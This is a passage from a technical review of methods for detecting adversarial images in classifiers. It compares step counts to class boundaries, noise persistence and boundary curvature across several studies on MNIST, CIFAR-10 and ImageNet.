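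- L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser behind the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, was slower than the others.

This left the basic iterative method, its Euclidean-norm version, the saliency-map attack, and a decision-based attack that uses only the classifier's labels. They changed the two iterative methods to stop as soon as the label changed and, to compare counts, raised the limit from 10 iterations to 500. With those changes, the basic iterative method gives a step count as defined earlier, taking equal steps in the maximum norm and stopping when the label changes. The decision-based attack stops when the altered image is close enough to the one under test, so its count measures something different.

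The counts below and the CLEVER scores come from different networks. The counts come from three: a small MNIST network with 98.3% test accuracy, a version of GoogLeNet with 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and a 101-layer network with 77.4% on ImageNet. Each count is an average number of queries to the classifier, and the adversarial averages combine several attacks.

| Probe | MNIST, natural / adversarial | CIFAR-10, natural / adversarial | ImageNet, natural / adversarial |
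|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 148 / 16 | 65 / 14 | 4 / 1 |
| Basic iterative, Euclidean | 352 / 38 | 129 / 29 | 7 / 1 |
| Saliency map | 240 / 20 | 33 / 6 | 67 / 6 |
| Decision-based | 319 / 92 | 744 / 252 | 451 / 143 |

Natural images needed more queries than adversarial ones in every case. With the basic iterative probe, they needed about 9 times as many on MNIST, 5 times as many on CIFAR-10 and 4 times as many on ImageNet. These ratios are far below the ratios of CLEVER scores for Carlini and Wagner's images. One reason is that a count can't fall below 1, however close the boundary is. Another is that the averages include adversarial images made in a single step, which may lie well inside their new class.

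The small step counts on ImageNet are expected given the effect of image size, but they make it hard to rank images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the saliency-map and decision-based probes did comparatively well on ImageNet because each of their steps changes the image less, which gives a finer measurement.

### From a count to a test

To decide whether an image is adversarial, a defender needs to know which counts are unusually low. Zhao and colleagues ran a probe on 1,000 natural images and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the counts. For a new image with count $N$, the *z-score* is

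$$z = \frac{N - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They treat the image as adversarial if $z$ is below −1.28. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie below that point, so the test wrongly flags about one natural image in ten. Step counts can't be negative and may have a long upper tail, so their distribution may be far from normal. If it is, the researchers first apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every count to a suitable power or takes its logarithm.

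Suppose natural images take a mean of 60 steps, with a standard deviation of 20. The cut-off is then 60 − 1.28 × 20, or about 34 steps. An image that takes 14 steps has a z-score of −2.3 and fails the test, while one that takes 40 steps has a z-score of −1.0 and passes. The defender can stop the probe once it has passed 34 steps without a label change, because the exact count no longer affects the decision.

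The defender can set the cut-off without adversarial images, so the test depends less on guessing the attacker's method. Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that does need them. It compares a new image's step count with those of 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images, finds the 100 closest, and labels the image natural or adversarial by majority vote.

The separation score, applied here to step counts, covers all cut-offs, whereas a single cut-off gives only one pair of error rates. The table gives the basic iterative probe's separation scores on five networks and each network's test accuracy.

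| Network | Single step | Saliency map | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 0.992 | 0.992 | not tested | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.3% | 0.712 | 0.955 | not tested | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, 90.5% | 0.899 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, 96.2% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet, 77.4% | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.973 |

The weakest result is 0.712, for single-step images on the least accurate CIFAR-10 network. An older detector based on the local geometry of the network's internal values did better there, with 0.789. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the network's low accuracy explains the weak result. If a network classifies poorly, natural images also take few steps to move to another class, so their step counts overlap with those of the adversarial images.

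That is plausible, but the size of the attacker's step matters too. If natural images are close to the boundary, a fixed step of 0.05 can move them across it and leave them farther away than they started, as happened with the 0.88 input in the linear example. We can't separate these explanations using the table. The network with 90.5% accuracy was attacked with a step of the same size and scored 0.899, but it also had a different architecture. The network with 96.2% accuracy was attacked with a different method, a single step whose size was set in the Euclidean norm.

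For Carlini and Wagner's images, the figure also drops, from 0.998 on the first CIFAR-10 network to 0.918 on the second. The attack's constant $c$ was 0.02 on the first network and 0.6 on the second. The larger value may have left images farther past the boundary, which would raise their step counts. This is only a likely cause, because the networks again differ too.

Zhao and colleagues treated an image as adversarial if at least two of the four probes gave a low count at the cut-off of −1.28.

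| Images flagged as adversarial | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (false alarms) | 5.2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Single step | 99.1% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Saliency map | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% |

Some of the paper's other detection rates use a looser cut-off. To compare their results with a rival method's, the researchers lowered the required accuracy on natural images to that method's level, which was 74.0% on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative probe alone then detected 93.0% of the adversarial images, but it could also wrongly flag up to 26% of natural images.

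Even a 10% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. Among 10,000 images of which ten are adversarial, the test would raise about 999 false alarms. If it also caught all ten attacks, 99% of the flagged images would still be natural. A stricter cut-off raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. With the combined probes on MNIST, moving the cut-off from −1.28 to −2 lowered the false-alarm rate from 5.2% to 1.2% and the detection rate from 98.7% to 86.0%.

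False alarms may also be spread unevenly over natural images. The 2024 follow-up cites earlier findings that natural images the classifier gets wrong, and images unlike anything in its training data, resemble adversarial ones in tests of this kind. By contrast, the follow-up argues that *backdoored* images, which carry a small mark that an attacker has trained the network to associate with a chosen label, are often harder to move out of their predicted class than natural ones. A low step count is evidence that an image is near a class boundary, but an image can be there without an attacker having searched for the smallest change.

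### The count rises with the adversarial image's confidence

In Carlini and Wagner's attack, $\kappa$ sets the logit margin that the attack tries to give the new class. A margin of 2 gives that class a confidence of at most 0.88, and a margin of 8 at most 0.9997. Zhao and colleagues attacked their 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images at five values of $\kappa$ and then measured how many iterations a second attack needed.

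| $\kappa$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iterations | 1.01 | 10.36 | 20.28 | 31.29 | 42.59 |
| MNIST, Euclidean length of the first change | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10, iterations | 1.37 | 8.53 | 17.29 | 24.47 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length of the first change | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

At $\kappa = 0$, nearly every image changes label at the first step. The number of steps then rises almost linearly, by about five on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10 for each extra unit of margin. Equal steps down a nearly constant slope would produce this pattern. The CLEVER scores also rise, from about 0 to 0.17 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

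The attacker can raise the step count with a fairly small increase in the length of the change to the image. On MNIST the count grows more than fortyfold while the change becomes only 48% longer. On CIFAR-10 the change becomes 2.4 times as long, but at 0.99 it is still shorter than a single sign step of 8/255.

So a minimum-norm image has a low count because the attacker stopped at the boundary. Other adversarial images needn't have low counts, which may be why Yu and colleagues found the opposite order for images from attacks that continued past the boundary. The inequality roughly indicates where the order could reverse. If the changes at $\kappa = 0$ are close to the natural images' boundary distances, then the MNIST images at $\kappa = 8$ are on average at most 0.82 from a boundary, less than half the natural distance of 1.71. The CIFAR-10 images at $\kappa = 8$ could be as far as 0.58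 away, compared with 0.41 for natural ones. The experiment has no counts for natural images under the same settings, so it doesn't show whether the order reversed.

An attacker who knows about the test can exploit this by raising the logit margin, which has an ordinary gradient. The table shows that raising the margin raises the step count. The attacker therefore doesn't need to add the count itself to the attack's loss, which Zhao and colleagues argue is impractical because the count has no usable gradient and every evaluation would require a complete search.

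They tested that attack on MNIST with values of $\kappa$ up to 20. The basic iterative probe caught every adversarial image up to $\kappa = 15$ and all but about 3% at $\kappa = 20$. If the step count keeps growing at the rate in the table, it would be about 105 at $\kappa = 20$, still below the average of 148 for natural images on the other MNIST network. The attack may have stopped too soon. A second detector, which looks for images that differ too much from natural ones, caught the remaining 3%.

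The CIFAR-10 experiment used an adversarially trained network and counted an attack as successful only if its change had a Euclidean length of at most 1.6. Without the step-count test, 72% of attacks succeeded at $\kappa = 0$, 21% at $\kappa = 10$, and none from $\kappa = 15$ upward, because the required changes were too long. With the test, no more than 3% succeeded at any setting. An attack needed a high margin to pass the test and a short change to stay within the limit, and attacks on this network rarely achieved both. An ordinary network is easier to attack within this limit, since the changes in the table reached $\kappa = 8$ on CIFAR-10 with a length of only 0.99.

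## Adversarial inputs made to be confident or noise-resistant need more steps

Zhao and colleagues flag an image as adversarial if changing its label takes unusually few steps. Two years earlier, Yu and colleagues proposed a test that flags an image if changing its label takes unusually many steps. (Other papers often cite this work as Hu and colleagues, because the published version lists the two lead authors in the opposite order.) Both groups reported that their test worked.

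Yu and colleagues start from the observation that random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, yet a gradient search quickly finds a path from the image to almost any other class. Noise can easily change the label of an adversarial image that is just past a class boundary. An attacker can make the image resist noise by moving it deeper into the new class, but it then needs many steps to reach any other class. Yu and colleagues therefore expected most adversarial images to fail either a noise test or a step test.

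### Counting steps to a random class

They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and ResNet-101, a widely used network with 101 layers. They took three measurements of each image:

- the total change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pixels;
- the number of steps to a randomly chosen target class, $K_t$, with a step size of 0.005 and a limit of 200 steps;
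- the number of steps to any other class, $K_u$, with a step size of 0.2 and a limit of 1,000 steps.

Both searches keep every pixel within 0.03 of its starting value. An image fails the test if any of the three numbers is above its threshold.

The search multiplies the raw gradient by the step sizes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that it omits the usual sign operation, and report that Yu and colleagues did this intentionally. Tramèr's group suspects that sign steps would have made the test more effective.

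Yu and colleagues first made ordinary adversarial images by moving each photograph toward a chosen wrong class for up to 400 iterations. Natural photographs needed very few steps to reach a random class, and the adversarial images needed about as many. Step count therefore didn't separate the two groups, although the noise test did so perfectly.

They then repeated the attack, this time also keeping the network's probabilities stable under noise. After about 100 iterations, the new images began to pass the noise test. At almost the same point, their step counts began to rise above those of natural photographs, and by 400 iterations the middle 40% of the two groups barely overlapped. (The full ranges could overlap a good deal more, since most images lie outside the middle 40%.)

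Both experiments used the same network, photographs and step-count search. Only the attacker's goal differed, so the extra steps come from how the attacker made the images.

### Why ordinary adversarial images had natural counts

An image just past a boundary is close to its original class, but a search with a target chosen at random from a thousand classes rarely targets that class.

An example classifier takes three numbers as input and uses them unchanged as its logits for classes A, B and C. It labels the natural input (10, 6, 2) as A with a confidence of 0.98. The table gives the number of steps of Euclidean length 0.5 that each input needs to reach another class along the shortest path.

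| Input | Label | Steps to any other class | Steps to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, (10, 6, 2) | A | 6 | 12 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary at (8, 8, 2) | B | 1 | 10 |
| Adversarial, first two logits swapped, (6, 10, 2) | B | 6 | 12 |
| Adversarial, more confident, (6, 14, 2) | B | 12 | 17 |

The input at the boundary takes one sixth as many steps as the natural input when any other class counts, but almost as many when the target is class C. Zhao's distance estimates for the fifth most probable class showed the same effect.

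The ordinary attack of Yu and colleagues resembles the third row. They designed it to swap the probabilities of the right class and the chosen wrong class and leave the other 998 unchanged. If it succeeds, the new class leads each of those 998 classes by the same logit margin as the original class did, so a similar step count is to be expected.

The last row shows that higher confidence raises both counts. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the setting $\kappa$ controls the confidence. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) traces the attack's path on a classifier that models what each class of image looks like. The attack first moves the image into the target class until it has the margin that $\kappa$ requires. It then shrinks the change while keeping the image inside the class, so with a large $\kappa$ the final image stays well past the boundary.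 A very large $\kappa$ pushed images so far from natural ones that a detector caught nearly all of them, which limits how far an attacker can raise the counts this way.

### What noise resistance adds

When the boundary between classes is flat, moving an image slightly farther past it can be enough to make the image resist noise. In the linear example, the 0.99 input is labeled B with a confidence of 0.56 after eight sign steps. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel would return it to A about 21% of the time. After a ninth step, the same noise would return it to A only about 0.1% of the time, but a gradient search would still need only two steps.

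Real adversarial images seem to lie in narrower regions. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured the probability of the original class around adversarial CIFAR-10 images, along the direction of the attack and random directions perpendicular to it. The adversarial images lay in cone-shaped regions with the original class on the sides. Noise moves an image mostly sideways, and so out of the cone. To make an image resist noise, an attacker probably has to move it deeper, to where the cone is wider.

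The slope may also affect the number of steps. If the network's probabilities barely change under noise, the image may lie where the slope is gentle, and raw gradient steps are shorter there. Yu and colleagues reported step counts but not distances, so their result doesn't show whether the noise-resistant images were farther from a random class, or by how much.

### How well the combined test worked

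Yu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about all three measurements and tried to pass them. These attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.1, which often distorted the image visibly. They used either the cross-entropy loss or Carlini and Wagner's logit-margin loss. Each was tested with three learning rates, which set the size of the attacker's own steps. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each measurement detected when it wrongly flagged 20% of natural images.

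| Attacker's loss | Learning rate | Noise | Steps to a random class | Steps to any other class | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Logit margin | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Logit margin | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
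| Logit margin | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

With 20% false alarms allowed, the combined test caught at least 49.0% of adversarial images in every case, while a measurement unrelated to tampering would catch 20%. At the lowest learning rate, the noise test caught most of the adversarial images. At higher rates, most passed the noise test but needed too many steps to reach a random class. When Yu and colleagues allowed only 10% false alarms, the lowest share caught was 26.4%. On a second ImageNet network, Inception-v3, the lowest shares were 46.8% with 20% false alarms and 19.9% with 10%.

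The test did much better against attackers who didn't know about it. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel and a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 97.6% of images from the cross-entropy attack and 98.1% from the logit-margin attack. With changes of up to 0.1, it caught 89.6% and 57.0%, respectively.

Earlier work had suggested that attackers would struggle to imitate the surroundings of a natural image. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) designed an attack, OPTMARGIN, whose images resist small further changes. They found that the decision boundaries around these images still didn't convincingly resemble those around natural ones, but cautioned that they had studied only a few attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the detection rate of Yu's test to zero on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, however.

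### The two counts point in opposite directions

In the table above, the test using the count to any other class caught far fewer than 20% of the adversarial images. This test flags high counts, so high counts were much rarer among adversarial images than among natural ones. The running times show the same thing. Each step takes about the same time on a given network, so a search's running time roughly indicates its number of steps.

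| Average seconds per image | Natural | Adversarial, cross-entropy | Adversarial, logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.107 |
| ImageNet, steps to a random class | 0.403 | 1.057 | 3.46 |
| ImageNet, steps to any other class | 4.512 | 0.138 | 0.241 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, steps to a random class | 0.379 | 0.128 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, steps to any other class | 5.230 | 0.055 | 9.631 |

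On ImageNet, the search for a random class took 2.6 times as long on the cross-entropy images as on natural ones, but the search for any other class took about 33 times as long on natural images as on cross-entropy ones. The 200-step limit also gives a rough bound on the number of steps. The logit-margin images took 3.46 seconds, so each step took at least 0.017 seconds. Natural images therefore needed at most 23 steps on average to reach a random class.

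So Yu's experiment produced both the order that Zhao found and the opposite one. Factors other than the choice of target could also explain this. Saturation slows the search for any other class on confident natural images. An attacker trying to pass the test would also have aimed for low step counts, and evidently found them much easier to achieve for the nearest class than for a random one.

Adversarial images made with the logit-margin loss needed more than three times as many gradient steps to reach a random ImageNet class as those made with the cross-entropy loss. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the logit-margin loss pushing images much deeper into the new class.

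The combined test took about five seconds on a natural image, which Yu and colleagues call a drawback. Nearly all of that time was spent searching for any other class. This search did little to detect attacks aimed at a chosen class, but they kept it because it was crucial for detecting untargeted attacks. The combined test caught at least 53.8% of untargeted attack images at a 20% false-alarm rate.

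### Why CIFAR-10 breaks the test's assumptions

On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues tested 1,000 images on a 19-layer network. At worst, the combined test detected 37.4% of adversarial images at a 20% false-alarm rate and 18.7% at a 10% rate. Counting the steps to any other class detected no adversarial images in any setting, because saturation gave natural images very high counts.

They give two further reasons for the weaker results. The CIFAR-10 network could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a tenth of the ImageNet level, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the training images and to training without random alterations such as shifts or crops. They also argue that CIFAR-10 images lie farther from the boundary because they have fewer pixels. They therefore recommend the test only where natural images resist noise and lie close to other classes.

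The argument from pixel count rests partly on a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues that does not depend on the number of pixels. A better reason to expect fewer steps on ImageNet is that the gradient grows with image size, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured.

On CIFAR-10, the count also depended strongly on the attack. With a threshold that 20% of natural images exceeded, the share of adversarial images detected by their count to a random class ranged from 2.4% for the cross-entropy attack with a learning rate of 0.001 to 97.1% for the logit-margin attack with a learning rate of 0.1. The network, the step-count search and the limit on pixel changes were the same throughout, so an attacker could make high counts rare or common by changing only the loss and the learning rate.

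### Adversarial images that are farther from the boundary

Roth and colleagues directly compared images' distances to the nearest boundary. They estimated each distance by running DeepFool and then searching along its path for the exact crossing point. By default, their experiments used a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 93.8% test accuracy and adversarial images made with 20 steps of PGD under a maximum-norm limit of 8/255.

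Roth and colleagues wanted to know whether their detector, which measures how noise shifts the logits, worked only because adversarial images lie closer to the boundary. They ruled this out because the mean Euclidean distance to the boundary was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones.

They also found that the label changed, on average, 43% of the way along the straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version. The remaining 57% of the change took the image deeper into the wrong class. The ratio of 57 to 43 is 1.33, close to the ratio of 1.37 between the two mean distances.

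The inequality in the previous section allows this result if the attacker's change is longer than twice the natural image's distance. For an image at the average natural distance, that means longer than 0.54. A change of 8/255 in every pixel is more than three times that long. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest limit at which almost every attack succeeded, but with a limit large enough for the hardest images, attacks push easier ones well past the boundary.

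The gap of 0.10 is small, and it comes from one network and one attack. If DeepFool overestimated the distance more for adversarial images than for natural ones, the true gap could be smaller or even reversed.

### Comparing the studies

The table sets out the main comparisons. Some are step counts and others are distances or running times.

| Study | How the attacker made the images | Second search stopped at | Target of the second search | Step rule | Data and network | Adversarial images, compared with natural ones |
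|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, basic iterative probe | Several attacks, most seeking a small change | First label change, or 500 steps | Any other class | Equal sign steps | MNIST, small network; CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet; ImageNet, 101 layers | Fewer steps |
| Rottmann and colleagues | Smallest change that alters the label | 1,000 iterations | Any other class | Carlini and Wagner's attack, measuring distance | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Shorter distance |
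| Yu and colleagues, ordinary images | Swap the probabilities of two classes | Target class, or 200 steps | Random class | Raw gradient, 0.005 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | About as many steps |
| Yu and colleagues, noise-resistant images | The same, with stable probabilities under noise | Target class, or 200 steps | Random class | Raw gradient, 0.005 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | More steps |
| Yu and colleagues, running times | Targeted attacks with two losses | First label change, or 1,000 steps | Any other class | Raw gradient, 0.2 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | Much less time |
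| Roth and colleagues | Highest loss within 8/255 | Nearest boundary | Any other class | DeepFool, measuring distance | CIFAR-10, seven layers | Longer distance |

Much of the disagreement between Zhao and Yu comes from which classes their searches could end in. Both groups used a 101-layer network on ImageNet. Zhao's search could return an adversarial image to its original class, which was often just across the boundary, while Yu's usually had to reach a third class. Both groups found that natural images took longer than adversarial ones when the search could end in any other class.

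Rottmann and Roth most likely disagree on CIFAR-10 because the first attack went further in Roth's experiment. Rottmann's attacker looked for the smallest change, whereas Roth's kept raising the loss within a fixed range. Zhao's experiment with $\kappa$ supports this explanation, because the number of steps rose steadily as the attacker asked for a larger margin on the same network. The choice of target class can't explain the disagreement, since Rottmann and Roth both measured the distance to the nearest other class.

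On Zhao's CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, however, images made with repeated sign steps usually needed fewer steps to change label than natural ones, with a separation score of 0.86. Roth's images were also made with repeated sign steps, but they were farther from the boundary than natural ones. If Zhao's attack stopped soon after the label changed, that would explain the difference. The two networks also differed in accuracy, and Zhao counted steps while Roth measured distance.

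An experimenter could separate these effects by making four adversarial versions of each image on a single network: one stopped at the boundary, one with a fixed logit margin, one pushed as far as a fixed range allows, and one that resists noise. The experimenter would then search from each version and from the natural image for the nearest other class, and for a third class that is the same for every starting image. They would run each search once with raw gradient steps and once with steps of equal length, and record the starting margin and the net displacement.

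If the noise-resistant images needed more raw gradient steps but no more equal-length steps, the extra steps would come from small gradients. If they needed more of both and also moved farther, they would probably be deeper inside their class. Repeating the experiment on enlarged copies of the same images would show how much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comes from image size.

The existing results show that adversarial images have no characteristic step count. The count depends on where the attacker leaves the image, which class the second search must reach and how that search takes its steps. A test that flags only low counts can miss confident images, and one that flags only high counts can miss images left at the boundary. Flagging both extremes would still miss images with counts in the natural range, and the $\kappa$ experiment suggests that an attacker can aim for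 that range by choosing the margin.

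## How large the region is: random noise and long-distance travel

A short gradient path shows that the class boundary is close in at least one direction. It gives little information about how much of the space around the input belongs to the class, or how far the class extends in other directions. An input in a small region and an input near the edge of a large one can take the same number of steps to change class. To tell these cases apart, researchers add random noise to the input, or move it a long way while keeping the classifier's confidence high.

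### Why random noise rarely finds a near exit

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 pixels of the linear classifier's 0.99 input almost never changes the label. The squared changes add up to about 30.7, so the noise has a Euclidean length of about 5.5, more than three times the boundary distance of 1.66.

Every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, so each pixel's noise changes the margin by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. These changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only $0.005 \times \sqrt{3072} = 0.277$. To reach the boundary, the margin has to fall by 4.595, which is

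$$\frac{4.595}{0.277} = 16.6$$

standard deviations. The chance of that is about one in $10^{61}$. The noise spreads its length over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a more general version. They place each of two classes in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with the centres $2\varepsilon$ apart and a flat boundary midway between them. Because of concentration of measure, nearly every point is about $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. If the points fill the balls evenly, a random change of length up to $\delta$ leads to a wrong label with a probability of at most

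$$\left(1-\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\Big)^2\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for all but about one point in ten million, some change of length 0.2 is enough to cause a wrong label. A random change of length up to 0.5 mislabels at most 0.1% of points.

The proof allows only slightly uneven data. If the density can exceed an even spread by a factor of 1.01 per dimension, the limit grows by a factor of $1.01^{3072}$, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$, and no longer rules anything out. Natural images are far more concentrated than that, which is also a problem for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues.

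Sutton's group trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every image that a gradient attack could move to the other class, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of four lengths, from one to ten times the length of the attack's change. Even the longest random changes usually didn't change the label. Training on noisy images greatly reduced accuracy and didn't make the networks much harder to attack.

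### Persistence

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turn noise into a measurement. An input's *persistence* is the largest noise scale $\sigma$ such that, at every smaller scale, the classifier gives noisy copies the original label with at least a stated probability $\gamma$. They use $\gamma = 0.7$ and estimate the scale as follows:

1. Find a scale at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the label and a larger one at which fewer do. The program starts from 0.5 and 1.5, halving the first and doubling the second as needed.
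2. Test the scale midway between them.
3. If more than 70% of copies keep the label there, the midpoint becomes the new lower scale. Otherwise it becomes the upper one.
4. Repeat until the share is close enough to 70% or the program reaches its step limit.

The procedure uses only labels, so saturation and gradient masking can't affect it. It relies on the share falling steadily as the noise grows, so it could miss an early dip. With 1,000 copies, the sampling error in the share is typically about 1.4 percentage points, which near a flat boundary means an error of about 8% in the persistence.

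For a flat boundary at distance $d$, only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters. That part is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels, so the input keeps its label with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals 0.7 when $d/\sigma$ is 0.524, so

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{d}{0.524} = 1.91\,d$$

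For the 0.99 input this gives 3.16, far more noise than a picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 could survive.

Other shapes give other ratios. The table shows five regions in 3,072 dimensions, all with the same boundary distance $d$.

| Region around the input | Persistence divided by boundary distance |
|---|---|
| One flat wall | 1.91 |
| Two parallel flat walls, with the input midway | 0.96 |
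| Nine flat walls, all at right angles | 0.57 |
| A cube, with the input at its centre | 0.26 |
| A ball, with the input at its centre | 0.018 |

A ball gives the lowest possible ratio, because every region with boundary distance $d$ contains a ball of radius $d$. The ratio can exceed 1.91 if the nearest boundary belongs to a thin spike of another class that random noise almost always misses.

### Natural and adversarial images under noise

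Bell and colleagues measured 300 natural digits and 300 adversarial digits, made with L-BFGS, on each of 14 MNIST networks. They report the size of each attack as a "distortion", which *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell's thesis, 2024) defines as the Euclidean length of the change divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The table shows eight of the networks, with distortions converted back to lengths. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights during training, and a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.

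| Network | Test accuracy | Length of attack | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, medium | 90.8% | 5.0 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, strong | 86.9% | 7.8 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.3% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.6% | 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
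| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

On the single-layer networks, adversarial digits withstood more noise than natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that these networks are so hard to fool that an attack has to change the digit a great deal, which often makes it more stable than a natural digit. The measurements are consistent with an attack that overshoots the boundary between the classes. If that boundary were flat, a persistence of 12.22 would put the image about 6.4 inside its new class, which is possible after a change of 7.8. On the larger convolutional networks, by contrast, adversarial digits have about a ninth of the persistence of natural ones.

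For natural digits, persistence divided by the length of the attack is between 0.25 and 0.30 on every network in the table except the one with four channels. Curvature can't explain why this ratio is far below 1.91 on the single-layer networks, because their boundaries are almost entirely flat. Several flat boundaries around each digit would lower the ratio. Attacks aimed at a chosen class would also lower it, because their length overstates the distance to the nearest class. The single-layer networks are therefore a better reference than 1.91, and compared with them, the larger networks' averages don't suggest unusually curved boundaries around natural digits.

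The low persistence of the adversarial digits is harder to interpret, because an attack that searches for a small change tends to leave the digit close to the boundary, where persistence is low whatever the shape of the region. An adversarial digit's region may be narrow, or the digit may just be near the boundary, and telling which requires measuring its distance to the nearest boundary.

The ImageNet experiment is more informative because most of its attacks continue after the label changes. Bell and colleagues used goldfinch photographs to attack two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, targeting 28 randomly chosen classes. With PGD, average persistence fell from 0.0162 for natural images to 0.0050 for adversarial ones on AlexNet, and from 0.0145 to 0.0012 on VGG-16. On Roth's CIFAR-10 network, PGD images lay farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones. If the same held for the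 goldfinches, the adversarial images would have to lie in much narrower regions, as in Roth's cones. But the two results come from different networks and images, so confirming this would require measuring distance and persistence on the same images.

The absolute values from ImageNet are also puzzling. Taken literally, they mean that noise strong enough to relabel 30% of copies of a natural image is slightly shorter than the change PGD made on the same network. On most of the MNIST networks, the noise has to be about seven times as long as the attack, and Sutton's random changes mostly failed even at ten times the length. The ImageNet noise and attacks may have used different pixel scales. If so, the comparison between natural and adversarial images still holds, but the ratio of persistence to distance is meaningless.

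### The shape of the boundary at the crossing

Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labels as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped abruptly around the crossing between the two classes and stayed low. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and rise at the same rate on the other side. They conclude that the boundary curves around the adversarial side, so adding noise to an image on either side tends to put it in the natural image's class.

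But noise doesn't always return an adversarial image to its original class. Bell and colleagues often saw the classifier assign a third class instead, so a defence that adds noise to recover the right label can fail even when it removes the wrong one.

They then measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. After locating a crossing point by repeated halving, they drew 5,000 random points very close to it and used an attack to find where each one met the boundary. They estimated the perpendicular as the direction in which these boundary points varied least. Lines between two natural images crossed at a slant, while lines from natural to adversarial images crossed closer to a right angle, but not exactly at one. If the boundary is flat, a line that travels a length $\ell$ before crossing at an angle $\theta$ starts only $\ell \sin\theta$ away from it, which is half the length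 of the path when the angle is 30 degrees.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured curvature more directly by computing the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalues describe how fast the slope changes in the directions where it changes most. On average, these eigenvalues were about ten times as large at adversarial images as at the originals.

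Softmax could cause part of this difference. In the linear example, the boundary is flat, but the confidence still levels off as it approaches 1. The second derivative of the confidence is therefore about three times as large at the adversarial input, with a confidence of 0.56, as at the natural input, with 0.99, and about 300 times as large as at an input with 0.9999. Comparing images of equal confidence, or using the Hessian of the logit margin, would remove this effect.

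Dziedzic and Krishnan also added increasing noise to adversarial images. The prediction changed from the adversarial class to the original one, then to an unrelated class once the noise overwhelmed the image. The range of noise levels that recovered the original class shrank as the attacker made larger changes, and eventually disappeared. So an attacker can avoid both low persistence under noise and a low step count by making larger changes to the image.

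### High confidence far from natural images

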